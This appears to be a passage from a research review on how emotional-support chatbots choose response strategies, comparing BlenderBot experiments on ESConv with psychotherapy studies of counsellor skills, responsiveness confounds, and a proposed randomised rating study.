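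All the models were versions of BlenderBot, a chatbot with 90 million parameters. The main version predicted a strategy from the conversation and then wrote the reply. Another drew its strategies at random in ESConv's proportions, so its replies contained roughly as many questions overall, but at arbitrary moments. A third was trained on the ESConv conversations without the strategy labels, and a fourth had no ESConv training. The table shows the main version's wins and losses, excluding ties.

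| Compared with | Exploring | Comforting | Suggestions | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strategies | 54–37 | 47–39 | 48–27 | 53–35 | 56–36 |
| ESConv training without labels | 50–34 | 54–34 | 47–39 | 52–35 | 51–34 |
| No ESConv training | 65–25 | 75–20 | 72–21 | 71–24 | 73–20 |

The overall preference over random strategies is significant at the usual 0.05 level, but the preference over training without labels only at the 0.1 level. Learning from the human conversations made a much bigger difference than learning the labels.

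The comparison with random strategies mainly tests timing. Timing seems to matter most for suggestions and least for comfort, where the difference isn't significant. (Liu and colleagues mark the result for suggestions as significant only at the 0.1 level, but a sign test on 48 against 27 gives about 0.02.) This makes sense because advice is often useless before the seeker has explained the problem, while ESConv's supporters offered comfort at a fairly steady rate throughout.

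Random choice is a weak baseline, though. Nearly a fifth of the random model's messages would have fallen under Others, the category that includes pleasantries, regardless of what the participant had just said. People evidently notice bad timing, but the test didn't compare a predicted strategy with another that a competent supporter might have chosen.

The winning model also sampled its strategies from its predicted probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely one. Its mix of strategies over 300 conversations stayed close to ESConv's. The result therefore supports reproducing the range of strategies that supporters choose, as supervised training aims to do, more directly than it supports always choosing the most likely strategy, as a match reward teaches.

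It is hard to know how much of this applies to current systems. The random model also lost on fluency, although a badly timed strategy need not make a sentence less fluent. The small model probably wrote clumsily when the strategy didn't fit, and may have lost some votes because of it. The model behind CARE has nearly 90 times as many parameters. A model of that size can write a fluent reply under almost any strategy, and it can soften a premature suggestion by first acknowledging the seeker's feelings. The choice of strategy could therefore matter less than it did in 2021, or it could matter more because fluency no longer separates one system from another.

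Liu and colleagues report which model people preferred, but not whether their distress fell. The later human tests of MultiESC and One-by-One don't show this either, because neither involved people seeking support for themselves.

### Counsellors responding on cue

Psychotherapy researchers ran comparable experiments with human counsellors in the 1970s, and Goates-Jones reviews several of them. In a 1977 experiment by Hill and Gormally, 48 students each talked with one of two psychologists. About once a minute, a light signalled the psychologist to restate, reflect feelings or ask an open question. Students talked about their own feelings more after open questions than after the other two responses. Highlen and Baccus (1977) found no difference between reflections and open questions about feelings among 40 participants. Barnabei (1974) found no difference between reflections, open questions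 and confrontations among 20 participants.

The schedule prevented the psychologists from choosing a response to suit the student, which removed one source of bias but also the judgement that makes a response useful. Goates-Jones criticises the experiments for removing this judgement, and the same criticism applies to the random version of BlenderBot. The experiments also measured how much people talked about their feelings, which may have little to do with whether they felt better.

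### What explains a helpful response

A 1988 study by Hill, Helms and colleagues, which Goates-Jones describes, let therapists choose how to respond. Eight therapists each treated one anxious or depressed client for up to 20 sessions. After each session, therapist and client watched the video and separately rated how helpful each of the therapist's responses was, from 1 (extremely hindering) to 9 (extremely helpful). The researchers sorted more than 16,000 therapist responses into nine types.

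| Type of response | Share of responses | Clients' average rating | Therapists' average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-disclosure | 1% | 7.13 | 5.73 |
| Interpretation | 8% | 6.77 | 6.57 |
| Paraphrase (restatements and reflections) | 20% | 6.71 | 6.46 |
| Approval | 6% | 6.67 | 6.25 |
| Confrontation | 5% | 6.49 | 6.38 |
| Information | 24% | 6.46 | 6.29 |
| Open question | 13% | 6.33 | 6.42 |
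| Direct guidance | 5% | 6.28 | 6.42 |
| Closed question | 19% | 6.24 | 6.13 |

The type of response was significantly related to how people received it, but it explained only about 1% of the variance beyond what the other measured factors explained. The published averages suggest that, for clients alone, response type by itself explains about 1.8% of the variance in ratings. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a random paraphrase would get a higher rating than a random closed question about 59% of the time.

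Clients and therapists also disagreed about what had helped. Clients rated self-disclosure highest of the nine types, while therapists rated it lowest.

The therapist's intention, the client's state just before the response, and the combination of the two each explained more than the response type did. The researchers measured the client's state with the Experiencing Scale, which uses seven levels to rate how deeply a client is exploring their inner experience. Clients at low levels found it most helpful when the therapist explored their feelings and behaviour through paraphrase, interpretation or confrontation. Clients at higher levels rated all the types about equally helpful.

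If the finding carries over to emotional-support chats, the choice of strategy matters a good deal when a seeker is disengaged and very little when they are already exploring the problem. Match rewards don't reflect this difference, because they give the same credit for a match at every turn. ESConv also doesn't record the purpose behind a supporter's choice.

The 1% reflects the differences that remained after experienced therapists had chosen responses they thought suitable. The study included few of the blunders a poor planner might make, such as giving advice in the first message, so choosing well could have a larger effect than 1%.

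In Goates-Jones's own study, the skill the therapist used, together with what the client had just been talking about, did not predict either clients' or therapists' helpfulness ratings. On average, clients rated restatements 6.92, reflections 7.23, and open questions about feelings 7.24, with standard deviations of about 1.5.

Reflections and open questions about feelings did make clients more likely to describe how they felt in their next turn. A response can have this effect without the client finding it more helpful. A developer who rewards a planner whenever the seeker's next message is emotionally open would therefore be rewarding it for getting seekers to talk about their feelings, whether or not they found the response more helpful.

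### The same technique with different clients

*Therapist Techniques and Client Outcomes* (Hill, 1989) describes eight such treatments case by case. Hill argues that averaging loses useful information, because a technique that helps one client and fails with another appears to have no effect.

Clients can react differently to the same strategy. One client, Sandy, liked being asked an open question about what she needed from men, because it made her reconsider whether she needed them as much as she had thought. Another client, Gloria, found open questions frightening. Sandy also wished her therapist had confronted her more, whereas a third client, Molly, said she would have ended therapy with a confrontational therapist. A planner that learned only the average effect of open questions on Sandy and Gloria would have no useful guidance for responding to either of them.

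Whether advice helped depended on its timing as well as on the client. One client, Lucille, answered her therapist's early suggestions with reasons why they wouldn't work, but accepted later ones more readily. Hill thinks the therapist had suggested solutions before understanding the problem. Another client, Jane, wanted advice and found it helpful after she and her therapist had explored the situation.

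Some techniques helped more consistently. Approval and interpretation were helpful in every case, although approval made up only 6% of responses and ESConv's list of strategies leaves out interpretation. Hill warns against concluding that therapists should use only the most helpful techniques. Many of the best interpretations came late in treatment, once the client trusted the therapist, and therapists used questions and approval before and after them. The eight clients were also all motivated women who had never been in therapy, so other people might respond differently.

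Hill also found that clients sometimes reported negative reactions on the research forms but hid them from their therapists, particularly when the therapist didn't ask how they were reacting. This is a problem for any reward that a judge model derives from the seeker's next message, since a seeker may reply politely even if the last message hurt them.

### Skill use across a course of treatment

Supportive counselling as a whole helps people. In *Association of Machine Learning Rated Supportive Counseling Skills with Psychotherapy Outcome*, Zhang, Goldberg and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 31 randomised trials in which supportive counselling had about 75% of the effect of established treatments. They wanted to know whether particular skills account for some of that benefit.

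One study analysed 2,974 sessions from a university counselling centre, involving 610 clients and 48 therapists. Software transcribed the recordings and classified about 846,000 therapist statements. Clients' average distress fell from 1.88 to 1.26 on a scale from 0 to 4.

The analysis makes two comparisons, both accounting for the client's initial distress. The first compares therapists, to test whether clients of those who used a skill more than their colleagues finished with less distress. The second compares clients of the same therapist, to test whether those who received more of the skill did better than the others. Negative numbers in the table mean less distress at the end, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

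| Skill | Between therapists | Within a therapist's caseload |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | −0.08 (−0.16 to −0.004) | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |
| Reflections | −0.09 (−0.17 to −0.01) | −0.03 (−0.11 to 0.05) |
| Empathy | 0.03 (−0.04 to 0.10) | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.03) |

Therapists who asked more open questions or used more reflections had clients with slightly better outcomes. When a therapist's use of reflections was one standard deviation above average, clients finished roughly 0.07 points lower on the distress scale, where the average improvement was 0.62 points. Both confidence intervals only just exclude zero, and Zhang and colleagues ran six such tests without preregistering the study, so the finding needs replication.

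Neither skill was associated with outcome within a therapist's caseload. This comparison is closer to what a planner does, because it concerns how one therapist treated different people. The comparison between therapists is harder to interpret. Therapists who reflect a lot may also be warmer or better trained, so reflections might be more a sign of good practice than a cause of improvement. Neither comparison accounts for when in a session the therapist used the skill.

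The skill definitions come from motivational interviewing, a counselling approach that helps people work through mixed feelings about changing something such as their drinking. They don't exactly match ESConv's strategies. The reflection category covers both Restatement and Reflection of Feelings, and "Tell me more" counts as an open question. The software also got about 30% of words wrong when transcribing, and its F1 score against human coders was 0.83 for open questions but 0.61 for reflections. Errors like these tend to hide real associations, which may partly explain the null results.

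Four of the eight researchers own shares in Lyssn.io, which develops software for evaluating therapy, so they have a financial interest in showing that automatic skill ratings predict outcomes. They reported the four null results plainly, but it would be reassuring if an independent team repeated the analysis.

### Reflections without regard to quality

*Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis of 43 samples with 2,710 clients. It found almost no relationship between the presence or frequency of reflections and how well therapy went. The average correlation was 0.02 for effects within a session, 0.01 for measures taken after a session, and 0.03 for outcomes after therapy.

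Elliott and colleagues counted a correlation as zero when it was reported only as not significant, which would pull the averages towards zero. But the true correlation is unlikely to be large, since the 95% confidence interval for outcomes after therapy runs from −0.06 to 0.13.

Zhang and colleagues say their result for reflections is inconsistent with this meta-analysis, and suggest that differences between the clients may explain why. Most of the earlier studies concerned motivational interviewing for substance use or unsafe sex, while the students mainly had anxiety, depression or academic problems. That explanation may be right, but the results differ less than they seem to. The simple correlation between reflections and final distress in the student data was −0.09, equivalent to a correlation of 0.09 with a better outcome, which is inside the meta-analysis's interval.

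Empathy looks more important than the number of reflections. Earlier meta-analyses cited by Elliott and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between therapists' empathy and outcome, or about 8% of the variance. Zhang and colleagues point out that those studies relied mainly on clients' impressions of empathy, and that studies using outside observers have not found the link. It is plausible that outcome depends on whether clients feel understood and not on how many reflections they hear.

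A client can react very differently to two therapist responses that a coder would label as reflections. Elliott and colleagues closely examine two such responses from one client's therapy. In a late session, the client worries about whether she can assert herself without becoming too aggressive. The therapist sums up the balance she is trying to strike, and the client agrees while the therapist is still speaking. In an earlier session, the therapist guesses wrongly about why the client feels like a failure. The client sighs, stays silent for almost nine seconds, and says no.

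### Why a useful skill can show no correlation

All these correlations share a weakness, because therapists don't choose skills at random. Stiles, Honos-Webb and Surko (1998), in *Responsiveness in Psychotherapy*, define responsiveness as behaviour that changes with the emerging situation, including what people learn about each other as they talk. They contrast it with ballistic action, which follows its original course regardless of what happens. For example, a therapist is being responsive when they drop an interpretation because the client has become defensive.

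If therapists give each client as much of a skill as that client needs, clients will receive different amounts but benefit equally, so amount and benefit will not be correlated. Suppose three clients need 2, 5 and 8 reflections in a session. Each improves by 3 points if the therapist gives the right number, and by half a point less for each reflection too many or too few.

| | Client A | Client B | Client C | Average improvement |
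|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections needed | 2 | 5 | 8 | |
| Perfect adjustment: reflections given | 2 | 5 | 8 | |
| Improvement | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Partial adjustment: reflections given | 2 | 4 | 6 | |
| Improvement | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| No adjustment: reflections given | 5 | 5 | 5 | |
| Improvement | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

If the therapist adjusts perfectly, every client improves by the same amount, so a researcher would find no relationship between reflections and improvement. If the therapist adjusts only partially, the clients who receive the most reflections improve the least, and the correlation is −1. The researcher might conclude that reflections do harm, although clients B and C would both have benefited from more of them. The partially adjusting therapist also does better on average than the one who gives every client five reflections.

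Therapists in the 1988 study seem to have made such adjustments. They asked more closed questions when clients had been more depressed at the start, with a correlation of 0.81 across eight cases. Clients who were asked more closed questions later showed smaller gains in self-concept, but this may have been because they were more depressed to begin with. With so few cases, neither correlation is precise.

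Zhang and colleagues checked whether clients' initial distress was related to how much therapists reflected or asked open questions. They found no association and considered such bias unlikely. The check is useful but incomplete, because two equally distressed clients can differ in how readily they talk, and a therapist discovers this only during the session.

If therapists have broadly similar caseloads, differences in clients' needs partly average out, so responsiveness should interfere less with comparisons between therapists. This could explain why Zhang and colleagues found associations across therapists but not within each therapist's caseload. A simpler possibility is that better therapists happen to reflect more.

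Goates-Jones describes a 1994 exchange on this question. Stiles and Shapiro had criticised what they called the drug metaphor, the assumption that if a skill is an active ingredient, clients who get more of it should improve more. Silberschatz replied that correlations remain useful if researchers measure better things, including responsiveness. Sechrest wanted more statistical power and more detailed measures of what clients need at the outset, and warned against giving up the search for effective elements. Stiles answered that no statistical technique could make up for a design that left out responsiveness.

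Stiles is right that a near-zero correlation doesn't show that a skill is useless, but it doesn't show that the skill works either, because an ineffective skill and a perfectly timed one can produce the same data. Researchers therefore have to test whether responsiveness explains the correlation. Silberschatz's proposal to measure responsiveness directly is more productive, and there is some encouraging evidence. *Treatment adherence* found that therapists who applied techniques more flexibly within a treatment tended to have better outcomes across their caseloads.

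### The same problem in ESConv's star ratings

Seekers in ESConv rated the helpfulness of every two supporter messages. The average rating after each strategy would be a misleading basis for deciding which strategies to reward, because the seekers also influenced which strategies the supporters chose.

Suppose half of the seekers at some stage are upset and half are calm. Upset seekers give 3.9 stars after a reflection and 3.5 after a suggestion, while calm seekers give 4.5 stars after either. Supporters sensibly reflect feelings with 80% of the upset seekers and 20% of the calm ones, and offer suggestions to the rest. The averages are then:

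- Reflection of Feelings: 0.8 × 3.9 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 4.02
- Providing Suggestions: 0.2 × 3.5 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 4.30

On average, suggestions appear to rate 0.28 stars higher than reflections, but they never cause a higher rating, and they cause a lower one when the seeker is upset. A planner trained on these averages would learn to advise upset seekers, whom advice helps least.

ESConv has one advantage over recordings of therapy. The supporters knew nothing about the seeker beyond what appeared in the chat, so the transcript contains nearly everything they were responding to. A model that used the whole conversation could in principle compare strategies used in similar situations. MultiESC's rating predictor is a step in this direction because it uses the conversation to estimate the star rating.

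Supporters who choose better strategies may also write better messages, and the estimated effect of the strategy would then include the effect of the writing. When nearly every supporter in a situation chose the same strategy, there is little evidence about what any other would have done.

Randomising the choice of strategy would deal with both. Experienced supporters could mark which strategies they would accept at a given point, the system could pick one of those at random, and a real seeker could then rate the reply. This would avoid the flaw in the experiments of the 1970s, because nobody would receive a strategy that the supporters thought unsuitable.

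If the choice between two equally common strategies explained 1% of the variance in star ratings, their averages would differ by about 0.18 stars, given how widely ESConv's ratings vary. The study would need only about 400 independent ratings of each strategy to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, though it would need more if the same seekers gave several ratings. It would also need more ratings to compare the effects on upset and calm seekers, but that comparison would be the most useful to a planner.
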